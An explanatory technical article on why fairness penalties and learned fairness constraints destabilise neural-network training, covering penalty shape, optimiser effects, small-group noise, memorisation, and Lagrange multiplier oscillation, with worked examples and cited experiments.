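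A kink also creates a threshold in λ. With the penalty ½w², the best $w$ is 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. With $|w|$, the best value is 1 − λ until λ reaches 1, and exactly zero after that. Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty, because a finite weight enforces the condition completely. In a convex problem, the threshold is the rate at which the classification loss would fall if the developer allowed a little more gap. Once λ exceeds that rate, opening the gap raises the penalty by more than it lowers the classification loss. In the toy census task the threshold is 4/3, the weight at which collapse became optimal.

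Training can behave quite differently on either side of the threshold. In the one-parameter example, the parameter approaches 0.1 smoothly when λ = 0.9. When λ = 1.1, it decreases slowly to just below zero, then jumps back to about 0.2, and this cycle repeats every dozen steps.

The Virginia experiment by Kliachkin and colleagues used absolute values, and the worst group's excess over the tolerance almost vanished as λ rose from 0.3 to 0.4. That resembles an exact penalty taking effect, but it is only weak evidence of one, because the excess counts only deviations above 0.05 and the remaining differences between groups could still have been close to 0.05. The loss also showed no clear sign of oscillation, since its standard deviation was 0.002 at each of the three nonzero values of λ.

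### Bounded and unbounded penalties

A gap between average scores cannot exceed 1, however extreme the parameters become. Its gradient shrinks as scores approach 0 or 1, because each person's contribution includes a factor of $h(1-h)$. Steps that are too large may make the scores oscillate or get stuck near 0 or 1, but the penalty cannot overflow.

A logit is the raw number that the logistic function turns into a score, and it can take any value. In the toy census task, replacing the squared gap in average scores with the squared gap in average logits lowers the weight at which swings begin from about 33 to about 1.1, and the parameters diverge above about 1.4. The logit penalty is exactly quadratic in the parameters, so it does not flatten out and contain the swings as the score penalty does.

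A signed gap in logits has a worse problem. Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (2021), prove that above some critical λ the penalised objective can fall without limit. Suppose an input $x$ is never negative and has a higher average in the favoured group $a$ than in group $b$. Make its coefficient more and more negative. Eventually the classification loss rises at a steady rate, the average of $xY$ over everyone, because only the people with positive labels get worse predictions. The penalty meanwhile falls at a rate of λ times the difference between the groups' averages of $x$. The penalty wins when

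$$\lambda>\frac{E[xY]}{E[x\mid a]-E[x\mid b]}.$$

In the toy census task, 20% of people both work long hours and earn a high income, and the share working long hours differs by 30 percentage points between men and women. The objective therefore has no minimum once the penalty weight λ exceeds 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and shorter steps only delay the divergence.

On the real Adult dataset, Bendekgey and Sudderth found a critical weight of about 0.066, caused by the input that marks a job in protective services. Few people have such a job, so the failure barely affected accuracy even though the cross-entropy became enormous. The formula predicted the weight at which training broke down. In a smaller artificial example, adding one extreme but correctly classified point left the unpenalised model unchanged but cut the penalised model's accuracy from 74% to 53%, while its demographic parity gap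 stayed at three points.

The problem is worse in a neural network, which learns the inputs to its final layer and can learn inputs that lower the critical weight. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained an image network from scratch to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities. With the signed logit gap between men and women as the penalty, training degenerated almost immediately, and the cross-entropy was about 1,000 times that of the competing methods. The failure was milder on two tasks that started from pre-trained networks. Bendekgey and Sudderth suggest that pre-training keeps training from reducing the penalty at the expense of prediction, but they did not test this by training the same network with and without pre-training.

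Passing the logits through a logistic function before averaging rules out this runaway, because the penalty then has a lower bound. It may also make optimisation harder. Bendekgey and Sudderth found slightly lower accuracy on large datasets, which they suspect comes from additional local optima. They also found that penalties with kinks took about ten times as long to converge as smooth ones built from the log of the logistic function.

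Gaps in average loss have a floor at zero but no ceiling. Suppose group 1 has the higher loss, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the groups' shares of the data. Then

$$L+\lambda|L_1-L_0|=(p_1+\lambda)L_1+(p_0-\lambda)L_0.$$

Once λ exceeds $p_0$, group 0's loss has a negative weight, so gradient descent makes that group's predictions worse. Cross-entropy does not limit this, because its gradient with respect to the logit grows towards 1 in magnitude as a prediction gets worse. The direction reverses only when group 0's loss exceeds group 1's, and large steps can carry the loss far past that point.

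Jain and colleagues divide the smaller rate by the larger, which keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The inverse ratio would make the penalty grow without bound as the smaller rate approaches zero.

The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, which compares the two groups' score distributions, has no upper limit in general. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ and scores between 0 and 1, however, it cannot exceed $1/\sigma^2$. Lowering the bandwidth from 10 to 1 raises this limit from 0.01 to 1, which may explain why reducing the bandwidth ruined the network's decisions on the Adult dataset even though λ stayed the same.

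### Signs of instability in fairness experiments

*Fairness via Independence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their work on the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, reports a sudden change at a large weight. They trained networks on Adult with seven fairness weights, each combined with seven strengths of a second penalty on parameter size. Raising the fairness weight from 0.05 to 0.1 more than doubled the demographic parity gap at all seven strengths. With the weakest parameter penalty, the gap rose from 2.8 to 7.9 points while accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.0%. In a simple trade-off, the gap would have shrunk as accuracy fell. Overshooting is a plausible explanation, but final accuracies and gaps cannot show whether the loss oscillated.

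A wider gap at a higher weight can also have a cause other than instability. Jain and colleagues saw this with a network that predicted reconviction from the records of 156,702 people released from prison in Florida. They penalised differences in false positive rates computed from the network's scores. As λ rose past 0.2, the penalty kept falling, but the false positive rates computed from actual decisions moved apart again, because closer average scores do not guarantee closer false positive rates in the decisions.

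Jain and colleagues passed the scores through a second logistic function to bring the penalty closer to the decisions. The decisions then tracked the penalty more closely, but accuracy fell further, and at higher weights they saw "strong signs of instabilities" in the penalty and its variance. This is direct evidence of unstable fairness training, but the cause is unclear. The function as printed is almost a straight line, mapping scores to values between 0.38 and 0.62, so it would not create the sharp curvature that a steep function would.

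Raising the ratio penalty to a higher power made fairness improve more smoothly. This fits the kink explanation, because the penalty has a kink at equal rates when the power is 1 but not when it is larger. A power of 3 worked best on the Florida data, while a power of 4 did not reach the best fairness.

### What the optimiser changes

The limit of 2/η applies to plain gradient descent, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists corrections for rescaled steps, momentum and batch size. The fairness experiments described above do not isolate any of these factors, so their effect on training with a dominant penalty has to be inferred from the general theory.

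Plain gradient descent uses the gradient at its full size. When the penalty dominates, doubling λ roughly doubles each step. Adam, the optimiser that Jain and colleagues used for the Florida data, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. With $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, it computes

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

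and moves the parameter by approximately $-\eta\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, so do $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$, and the step stays the same. A larger λ therefore doesn't produce ever longer steps.

With Adam, a large λ tends instead to stall learning of the task. Suppose that for one parameter the classification gradient is always 0.1, while the penalty's gradient is 1 on half the mini-batches and −1 on the other half. The penalty's gradient averages to zero, but its square still adds to $v_t$. Without the penalty, Adam moves the parameter by η per step. At λ = 1 the average move is about a tenth of that, and at λ = 10 about a hundredth. Plain gradient descent would keep the same average move of 0.1η at any λ, but individual steps would vary more as λ grew.

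Adam can also produce sudden spikes in the loss. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces them on the quadratic ½θ². As the gradient shrinks, so does $v_t$, Adam's running average of squared gradients, which lengthens the effective step until it passes the stability limit. The gradient then grows, but $v_t$ averages over a long history and rises too slowly to prevent the spike. In their experiments, the spike came when $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ reached about 38, as the theory predicts for $\beta_1=0.9$. Lowering $\beta_2$, which shortens the history, reduced the spikes.

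A squared fairness gap could cause loss spikes because its gradient shrinks as the gap closes, while its curvature remains. The spikes could therefore appear just when the penalty seems to have succeeded. Noise from the classification gradient would make them less likely by keeping $v_t$ from shrinking too far.

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step's direction to the new one. When each step uses the full dataset, this raises the curvature limit to 2(1 + β)/η. With β = 0.9, the one-parameter example becomes stable up to λ = 37, so the run that diverged at λ = 25 would converge. With small batches, momentum lowers the limit instead. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) that the curvature along the batch gradients levels off near 2(1 − β)/η. At β = 0.9 this is a nineteenth of the full-batch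 limit, and if it applied to the one-parameter example, it would allow a weight of only 1. Their experiments were on image classification with squared-error loss, and the small batches had at most 16 images from a set of 8,000. Between small batches and the full dataset, the limit rises gradually with batch size.

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a cap. This prevents the exponential growth but does not remove its cause. In the example with λ = 25 and a cap of 1, the parameter descends from 1 in steps of 0.1 and then alternates forever between 0.1 and 0, on either side of the minimum at 0.04.

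Gradient clipping can also hide a dominant penalty. Suppose the classification gradient has length 0.1 and the weighted penalty gradient has length 10, at right angles to it. Capping the combined gradient at length 1 shortens both by a factor of ten, so the penalty gradient is still 100 times as long as the classification gradient. The loss curve looks smooth, but the model learns the task at a tenth of its former speed.

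## How do small groups, small batches and memorised data distort the penalty?

Training estimates the true gap between groups from one mini-batch, or at most from the training set, and a heavy penalty multiplies any error in that estimate. In a small group, chance alone can produce a wide measured gap where no real one exists. When a network has memorised its training data, the measured gap in errors vanishes while the real one remains.

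### A gap made of noise

In a batch of 256 people where 10% belong to a minority and 20% of each group have positive labels, the positive labels belong to about 46 people from the majority and about 5 from the minority. An equal-opportunity penalty compares the average scores of these two sets of people. If nearly every score is close to 0 or 1 and the network recognises exactly half of the positive cases in each group, the true gap is zero. But with five people, the minority's measured rate can be 0.4 or 0.6, not 0.5. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25/5}$, or 0.22, and the majority's is 0.07, so the measured gap averages about 0.19 in size.

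With the absolute gap as the penalty and λ = 5, this noise adds about 0.94 to the training loss. That is more than the classification loss of a network that gives everyone a score of 0.5, which is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The squared gap has an exact formula. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of people from each group who enter the comparison, and let $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ be the variances of the scores within each group. Each group's average has the right expected value and a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The expected square of any quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the measured gap $\hat d$ satisfies

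$$E[\hat d^{\,2}]=d^2+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{n_0}.$$

In the example, the true squared gap is zero and the noise terms add up to about 0.055, nearly all of it from the minority. The real figure would be a little higher, because the number of minority members varies between batches and those with only one or two are especially noisy. On average, the noise is about what it would be if every batch had four minority members.

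Gradient descent lowers the whole right-hand side, so it can reduce the penalty either by closing the true gap or by making the scores within each group more alike. A network that gives everyone the same score has no gap and no variance, so noise adds to the pressure on a heavily penalised network to collapse. This pressure is greatest with demographic parity, which compares everyone, because a model that separates high earners from low earners within a group must have some variance. An equal-opportunity penalty uses only people with positive labels, and a perfect predictor would give all of them the same score.

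In the toy census task, let δ be the difference between the score for people who work long hours and the score for the rest. The true squared gap is 0.09δ². If each batch of $B$ people contains men and women in their usual proportions, noise adds 0.99δ²/$B$. With batches of 11, noise makes up half of the expected penalty, which has the same effect as doubling λ.

Noise also penalises predictions that are fair. Suppose the only input is a fact that predicts income as well as long hours do but is true of exactly half of the men and half of the women. A model that uses it has no true gap, so with the full dataset no weight would make the constant score optimal. In small batches, though, the fact will be more common in one sex than in the other by chance. If the penalty is the absolute gap, these chance differences make the constant score optimal above about λ = 2.7 with batches of 32. This critical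 weight grows with the square root of the batch size, so it is about 7.6 with batches of 256.

Some batches lack a group entirely. In the example of batches of 256 people, about one batch in 176 contains no minority member with a positive label, or roughly one per pass through a dataset the size of Adult. With batches of 32, more than half contain none. The average over an empty group is zero divided by zero, which software records as "not a number", and a single gradient step can spread that value to every parameter. The result looks like divergence, but a smaller step size will not prevent it. Skipping the penalty for such batches avoids the problem. A program that instead fills in zero for the missing average treats the other group's whole average as the gap and lowers that group's scores for no reason.

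### Removing the bias from batches

The classification loss is an average over people, so a random batch of any size gives the right value on average. Squaring batch averages, or dividing one by another, introduces bias. According to *f-FERM* (2023), a framework for penalties that measure statistical dependence, this bias can stop stochastic gradient descent from converging even when the objective is strongly convex.

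One solution is to replace the square with a maximum. For any gap $d$,

$$d^2=\max_w\,(2wd-w^2),$$

and the maximum occurs at $w=d$. For a fixed $w$, the expression in brackets contains $d$ but not its square, so a batch can estimate it without bias. The program must divide each group's total score by the number of people it expects from that group, not by the number who happen to be in the batch, and this also takes care of batches that lack a group. Training adjusts $w$ along with the network. Each batch moves $w$ slightly towards the gap measured in that batch, so $w$ becomes a running estimate of the gap built from many batches. The gradient of the penalty is then $2w\nabla\hat d$ instead of $2\hat d\,\nabla\hat d$, in which the same chance errors enter twice.

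Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, built an algorithm called FERMI on this principle. Their penalty is the exponential Rényi mutual information,

$$D=\sum_{j,r}\frac{p(j,r)^2}{p(j)\,p(r)}-1,$$

where $p(j,r)$ is the share of people who belong to group $r$ and receive prediction $j$. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, it equals the squared gap in average scores multiplied by $P(A=1)P(A=0)/(m(1-m))$, where $m$ is the overall average score. FERMI replaces the single number $w$ with a small table that has one entry for each combination of group and prediction.

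Lowy and his co-authors prove that FERMI converges for any batch size, even a single person, if the loss is smooth and every group appears in the data. Convergence here means reaching a point where the expected size of the gradient is below a tolerance ε. The number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁵, and a larger λ requires more iterations. Differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to protect individual records, also needs convergence at any batch size. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) explains that noisy mini-batch training could not work on the penalty's original form because nobody had an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

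However, convergence does not rule out collapse. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), a version designed to withstand changes in the data, includes a proof that compares the optimum with a network that predicts at random. The random network has no penalty and some finite loss $B$, so the penalty at the optimum cannot exceed $B/\lambda$. This guarantees a small gap at large λ but does not guarantee useful predictions.

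Lowy and colleagues tested batch sizes from 1 to 64 on Adult, using logistic regression. Their baseline was an ordinary model with a random share of its predictions changed to "low income", which narrows the gap without any fairness training. At a batch size of 1, none of the three earlier methods they tested beat this baseline. Their own method, FERMI, came close to its full-dataset results with batches of only 4. It also performed almost as well when the researchers hid the sex of 90% of the people in the training data, while the other methods barely beat the baseline. These models were linear, so the results confirm the problem with small batches but don't show how well FERMI works in a neural network under a heavy penalty.

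### Penalising only well-supported gaps

FERMI corrects for the sampling of batches, but it recovers only the gap in the training set, which is itself a sample. This problem is greatest in intersectional fairness, which compares groups defined by several attributes at once, such as older non-white women. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used a version of Adult that combines race, sex, age and native country. Its 4,522 training records contained about 228 overlapping subgroups. The average subgroup had 20 people, of whom only 5 were high earners. In groups this small, even a penalty computed from all the training data would mostly respond to chance.

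The paper proposes SAFER, a penalty that largely ignores a subgroup's gap until it is too large to be plausibly due to chance. For each subgroup $S$, SAFER computes the gap $\phi_S$ between the subgroup's true positive rate and everyone else's. To make the rates differentiable, it passes each score through a steep logistic function centred on the decision threshold, which gives values close to 0 or 1 for most people. It then computes a likelihood-ratio statistic $\Lambda_S$, which measures how much better two separate rates fit the data than one common rate does. The ratio $s_S=|\phi_S|/\sqrt{\Lambda_S}$ serves as the standard error of the gap, and the penalty averages

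$$\mathrm{softplus}\big(|\phi_S|-1.96\,s_S\big)$$

over the subgroups. Softplus is a smooth version of "the larger of this number and zero". The gate therefore opens when $\sqrt{\Lambda_S}$ exceeds 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level. At the threshold, the gate lets half of the gap's gradient through. For a gap five percentage points below the threshold, it lets through less than 1%, and for one five points above, more than 99%.

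SAFER also includes a small ungated term, weighted at 0.003, because without it the gradient fades as gaps shrink towards the threshold, and progress can stall. It computes group statistics from the full training set because they are unstable in mini-batches.

#### Why not use an ordinary significance test?

A simpler test would divide the gap by the standard error computed from the measured rates, which gives the Wald statistic. This test fails in tiny groups. Suppose five people have smoothed scores averaging 0.99, while the rate in a very large comparison group is 0.8. The estimated standard error is $\sqrt{0.99\times0.01/5}$, or 0.044, and the Wald statistic is 4.3, which looks highly significant. If the average rises to 0.999, the statistic rises to 14. Yet if the true rate were 0.8, five successes out of five would occur about a third of the time. The corresponding likelihood-ratio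 values, $\sqrt{\Lambda_S}$, are 1.3 and 1.5, both well below 1.96.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measured the effect by training networks on Adult with a penalty on the Wald statistic. In subgroups with fewer than 10 positive cases, the most extreme tenth of Wald values were at least 37 times as large as the likelihood-ratio values. Subgroups that only the Wald statistic flagged as significant made up 2.7% of the total, but among subgroups with fewer than 30 positive cases, they received 86% of the Wald penalty's final gradient, compared with 43% of SAFER's. In the finished models, SAFER usually left somewhat smaller gaps at equal classification loss, but the differences were modest compared with the variation between runs.

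The threshold depends on the network's scores, so training could also reduce the excess over the threshold by raising the threshold instead of narrowing the gap. The paper gives an example with one parameter θ, a gap equal to θ and a threshold equal to 2θ. Starting from θ = 1, an ordinary gradient step of 0.1 raises θ to 1.1. The gap widens, but the threshold rises from 2 to 2.2, so the penalty falls. SAFER prevents this with a stop-gradient, which treats the threshold as a constant when computing the gradient. The same step then lowers θ to 0.9, and the program recalculates the threshold afterwards. In practice, the average threshold fell slightly during training. On Adult it started at 0.281 and ended at 0.269, while on COMPAS it dropped from 0.128 to 0.110.

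#### Results on five datasets

The experiments used networks with two hidden layers and scored them on the certified gap. This is the distance between zero and the 95% confidence interval for a subgroup's gap, averaged over subgroups. A subgroup whose interval includes zero adds nothing to the average. The table gives the lowest test cross-entropy among settings whose certified gap was at most half that of an unpenalised network.

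| Dataset | Training records | Subgroups | Positive cases per subgroup | SAFER | Squared-gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,522 | 228 | 5 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 36 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 500 | 32 | 11 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 15,000 | 285 | 12 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ACS Coverage | 25,000 | 71 | 104 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER has the lowest loss on every dataset, but the margin is large only on Adult, where two penalties from the fairret library did even worse, at 0.427 and 0.462. The comparison also favours SAFER because its training objective closely resembles the scoring measure. On COMPAS, the squared-gap penalty narrowly missed the halving requirement, with a certified gap of 0.066 against a limit of 0.065.

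Much of the advantage on Adult comes from the steep logistic function, not from the gate. When the researchers removed that function and compared models with equally small certified gaps, the cross-entropy rose from about 0.43 to 0.57. Removing the gate made no difference on COMPAS. On Adult, it made no difference up to λ = 1, but the ungated version lost accuracy above that value.

The gate matters most on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, 70% of whom have good credit. An unpenalised network averaged only 0.3 certified gaps among 31 subgroups there, so a penalty had little to correct except noise. With SAFER, the cross-entropy stayed near 0.53 up to λ = 20 and reached 0.59 at λ = 100. Without the gate, it rose from 0.53 at λ = 1 to 0.60 at λ = 5 and about 0.69 at λ = 20.

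That final value is worse than the base-rate loss of 0.61 and almost exactly what scoring everyone 0.5 would produce. As with the Oklahoma network, this suggests that training barely moved the scores from their starting values. The steep logistic function may have contributed, because it magnifies differences between scores near 0.5 by a factor of five.

The contrast shows that SAFER needs its gate, but it does not show that every penalty needs one. On the same data, the ordinary squared-gap penalty, which has no gate, still reached a cross-entropy of 0.536 at λ = 200. Its gradient shrinks as the gap closes, whereas ungated SAFER behaves much like an absolute gap, whose gradient does not shrink. The two values of λ are not comparable, but the result shows that a suitable penalty shape can provide some of the protection that the gate does.

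A further experiment used artificial data with 34 small groups, of which 24 had a true positive rate 15 points lower than a large reference group and 10 had no real gap. The certified gap in the four largest disadvantaged groups averaged 2.3 points with SAFER, 4.7 without the gate and 4.3 with the squared-gap penalty, all at a cross-entropy of about 0.46. The paper treats these differences as suggestive because they were not statistically significant over ten runs.

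The ungated version also became erratic as its weight, λ, grew. Raising λ from 1 to 1.25 increased its average cross-entropy from 0.38 to 0.47 and the standard deviation between runs from 0.008 to 0.066.

#### Real gaps that stay uncorrected

A gate that filters out noise also filters out real discrimination when there is too little data to tell the two apart. In a separate test, the same 15-point gap was statistically significant in only 9% of groups with 5 positive cases, compared with 52% of groups with 30 and 95% of groups with 120. SAFER could therefore apply almost no pressure to correct a serious disadvantage for a small minority.

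Small groups sometimes benefit indirectly. In the artificial data, the average test gap for groups with about six positive cases fell from 20 points to 13, even though the gate was closed for most of these groups. All the disadvantaged groups had the same kind of disadvantage, so a correction learned from the larger groups probably carried over to the smaller ones. A group with a different kind of disadvantage would not benefit in this way.

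*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a gap that is not statistically significant as an open question, not as evidence of fairness. It suggests reporting the raw gap, the group's size and the smallest gap detectable with the data. Developers can also collect more data, pool related groups, or look for other evidence of harm, such as which inputs the model uses and how an organisation has treated the group.

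### When a network memorises its training data

Small groups can make the penalty too large, but it can also disappear when a network memorises its training data. A network that fits this data perfectly makes no errors on it in either group, so there are no differences in errors or losses to penalise, even if the network treats the groups very unequally on new data.

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* looked for this effect in 2021 with CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays. The researchers trained a large image network to detect five conditions and compared its AUC for men and women. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Without a penalty, the difference in AUC between the sexes averaged 0.002 on the training images and 0.047 on the test images. With a heavy equalized-odds penalty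 (λ = 1,000), the training difference stayed at 0.002, but the test difference rose to 0.087.

The paper concludes that penalties can make a network less fair on new data, but its test set of 234 images is too small to settle this, because the measured differences between the sexes are noisy. A separate validation set of about 45,000 images gives steadier estimates, and its average difference was 0.007 both with and without the equalized-odds penalty. These figures are stronger evidence that the penalty had almost no effect than that it did harm.

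A penalty on the difference in losses, also with λ = 1,000, harmed performance far more, cutting the average AUC on the training images from about 0.95 to 0.73. For one condition, partial lung collapse, the network's ranking was close to random.

The face-recognition experiments are clearer. The network learned to identify 9,177 people from their photographs, with a penalty on the difference in loss between men and women. In the test, it had to match each photograph of 1,000 other people to another of the same person. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps are in percentage points.

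| λ | Training accuracy, men | Training accuracy, women | Test accuracy, men | Test accuracy, women | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 88.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 79.7 | 80.2 | 93.4 | 89.1 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 32.8 | 34.1 | 90.9 | 86.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 1.2 |

At λ = 0.5, the penalty eliminated the men's advantage on the training data but barely changed the gap on new faces. Training accuracy fell by 15 to 18 points, so the penalty was still active, but the network met the fairness requirement only for the people it had trained on. At λ = 3, the network could no longer identify anyone in the training set, and the small remaining test gap reflects that failure.

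The damage may have occurred partly because a loss-gap penalty rewards worse predictions for the lower-loss group once λ exceeds that group's share of the data. Men made up 44% of the people in the training set, so λ = 0.5 was above that threshold if they had the lower loss.

Computing the penalty on separate images, which the network does not use to learn the main task, did not solve the problem in the face-recognition experiment. The researchers set aside 10% of the training images for this purpose, but at λ = 1 the test gap was 6.0 points, compared with 4.8 without a penalty. They suggest that the network overfitted the penalty to the separate images as well. On the X-rays, the AUC difference on the validation set rose from 0.007 to 0.010, even though the loss-gap penalty was computed on that set. Equal losses are therefore a poor substitute for equal AUC, regardless of overfitting.

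### A penalty that switches off during training

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, followed the penalty through training and varied the size of the network. They tested MinDiff, the main fairness penalty in the Responsible AI Toolkit of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. MinDiff compares the two groups' score distributions among people with positive labels. The network had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and they measured the gap between men and women in the false negative rate, the share of blond people the network missed.

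Blond men make up less than 1% of the images in this dataset. A random batch of 128 would contain about one, and nearly a third of such batches would contain none, so sampling noise and memorisation may both have affected the results.

The networks could fit all the training data once their width, the number of channels in the first block of layers, reached about 11. In a large network, the classification loss and the training gap both fell to zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, and the penalty had no further effect. At a width of 5, raising λ from 0 to 1.5 reduced the test gap from 48.8 points to 37.1. At a width of 64, the gap fell only from 42.5 to 41.6, which is within the margin of error, while the error rate rose from 5.0% to 5.4%. Size does not fully explain the penalty's weaker effect, because at a width of 9, still too small to memorise the data, the gap fell by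 only about two points.

Veldanda and his co-authors then tried to stop the large networks from memorising. Early stopping ends training when the classification loss on validation data starts to rise. Flooding reverses the classification gradient whenever the loss drops below a chosen level, which keeps the loss near that level and above zero. To compare methods, they set a separate decision threshold for each sex to keep the gap within 10 points, then measured the resulting error rate.

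For the widest network, the error was 5.8% without the penalty and 6.1% with it at λ = 1.5. Adding either early stopping or flooding to the penalty reduced the error to 4.7%. Both of these results include the penalty, so they do not show how much of the improvement early stopping or flooding would have produced alone. Flooding gave only small improvements on a second dataset, of birds photographed against land or water.

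The early stopping rule also mattered. When Veldanda and colleagues used the total loss, including the penalty, to decide when to stop training, the error was 6.8%, higher than without early stopping. This is probably because an untrained network has almost no gap between groups, so the total loss can be low before the network has learned much.

A demographic parity penalty, by contrast, remains after a network memorises the labels if the groups have different shares of positive labels, because the network reproduces that difference. When the absolute-gap penalty lowers the score $h$ of a person in group $a$ with a positive label, its gradient on the person's logit has size $\lambda h(1-h)/n_a$, where $n_a$ is the number of people in the group. The classification loss raises the same logit with a gradient of size $(1-h)/N$, where $N$ is the number of people in the data. Both gradients shrink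 at the same rate as $h$ approaches 1, so the penalty's gradient stays larger once $\lambda$ exceeds about $n_a/N$, the group's share of the data. The penalty can then undo the network's correct predictions one by one.

Later work shows that a network does not have to be very large to overfit to a fairness penalty. In the artificial-data experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, the network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. Every training step used all the training data, so there was no batch noise. In the groups with about six positive cases each, the squared-gap penalty with λ = 50 reduced the average gap by 9.0 points on the training data but only 3.7 on the test data. More than half of the training improvement came from fitting the particular examples in the training set and did not carry over to the test data. SAFER with λ = 15 had a similar classification loss and reduced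 the training gap by 9.8 points and the test gap by 7.1.

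## What happens when the weight is learned from a fairness limit?

A developer's requirement is usually a fairness limit, such as a gap between groups of no more than five percentage points, rather than a particular penalty weight λ. Constrained training starts from that limit and adjusts λ as the network trains, so the developer no longer has to search for a value. But λ and the network now change in response to each other, and this feedback can make both oscillate.

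### The constrained problem and the usual algorithm

If $d(\theta)$ is the gap and ε is the limit, the problem is

$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta)=d(\theta)-\varepsilon\le 0.$$

The gap $d$ is signed here, so this constraint limits only one group's advantage. Limiting the other group's advantage as well requires a second constraint, $-d-\varepsilon\le0$, with its own weight.

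The usual algorithm works with the Lagrangian, $L(\theta)+\lambda g(\theta)$, in which λ is a Lagrange multiplier and cannot be negative. The network takes descent steps on this expression and the multiplier takes ascent steps. The derivative with respect to λ is simply $g$, the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit, so the updates are

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\ \lambda+p\,g(\theta)),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(\nabla L+\lambda\nabla g),$$

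where $p$ is the multiplier's step size. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, describe this multiplier as a running total of past violations. It grows while the gap is above the limit and shrinks while the gap is below it.

When training settles, either the gap is below the limit and λ is zero, or the gap equals the limit and the two gradients cancel. In the second case, a fixed weight equal to λ would balance the gradients at the same point. With a limit, the developer doesn't need to know that weight in advance.

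### How a multiplier overshoots

We return to the one-parameter example, with a loss of ½(w−1)² and a step size of 0.1, and use $w$ itself as the gap. With a limit of 0.2, the solution is $w=0.2$ and λ = 0.8. The table shows a run that starts at $w=1$ and λ = 0, with $p=0.4$, and updates the multiplier before the parameter at each step.

| Steps taken | Multiplier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
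| 3 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.76 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 1.62 | −0.06 |
| 15 | 1.26 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

By step 3 the multiplier has passed its correct value, but the parameter has barely moved, so the gap stays above the limit and the multiplier keeps growing. When the gap reaches the limit at step 9, the multiplier is more than twice as large as it should be. It can fall only while the gap is below the limit, and it takes until step 19 to come back down. Meanwhile, the gap passes zero and the other group gains the advantage. The multiplier then falls too far, and the gap rises back to 0.35.

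A longer violation makes the overshoot worse. Twenty steps with an average violation of 0.5 would add 4 to the multiplier, five times the correct value. The penalty could then dominate training long after the network meets the limit.

Overshoot can lower accuracy as well as lengthen training. In an experiment unrelated to fairness, Sohrabi and colleagues trained an image classifier with a limit that let each layer keep at most 30% of its parts. Under the usual algorithm, every layer ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With a better-controlled multiplier, the layers stayed within two points of the limit, and test accuracy was 86.2%.

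### When do the swings appear?

Let $x$ be the parameter's distance from the constrained solution and $y$ the multiplier's distance from its correct value. Suppose the loss has curvature $a$, the gap changes by $b$ for each unit of the parameter, and $k=p/\eta$ is the multiplier's speed relative to the parameter's. For very small steps,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-ax-by,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=kbx.$$

Trying solutions proportional to $e^{st}$ gives

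$$s^2+as+kb^2=0,\qquad s=-\frac a2\pm\sqrt{\frac{a^2}{4}-kb^2}.$$

If $kb^2$ exceeds $a^2/4$, the square root is imaginary and both quantities oscillate. The oscillations decay at a rate of $a/2$, which does not depend on $k$, so updating the multiplier faster makes them more frequent but does not make them die out sooner.

In the example, $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $k$ is 4, well above the threshold of 0.25. Cutting $p$ from 0.4 to 0.025 removes the swings, but the gap then takes about 90 steps to come within 0.05 of the limit, whereas the oscillating run stays that close after about 50. A slow multiplier therefore avoids the swings but leaves the limit broken for longer.

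Measuring the fairness gap in percentage points instead of as a proportion multiplies $b$ by 100 and $kb^2$ by 10,000. A multiplier step size that worked when the gap was a proportion can therefore cause large swings when it is in percentage points.

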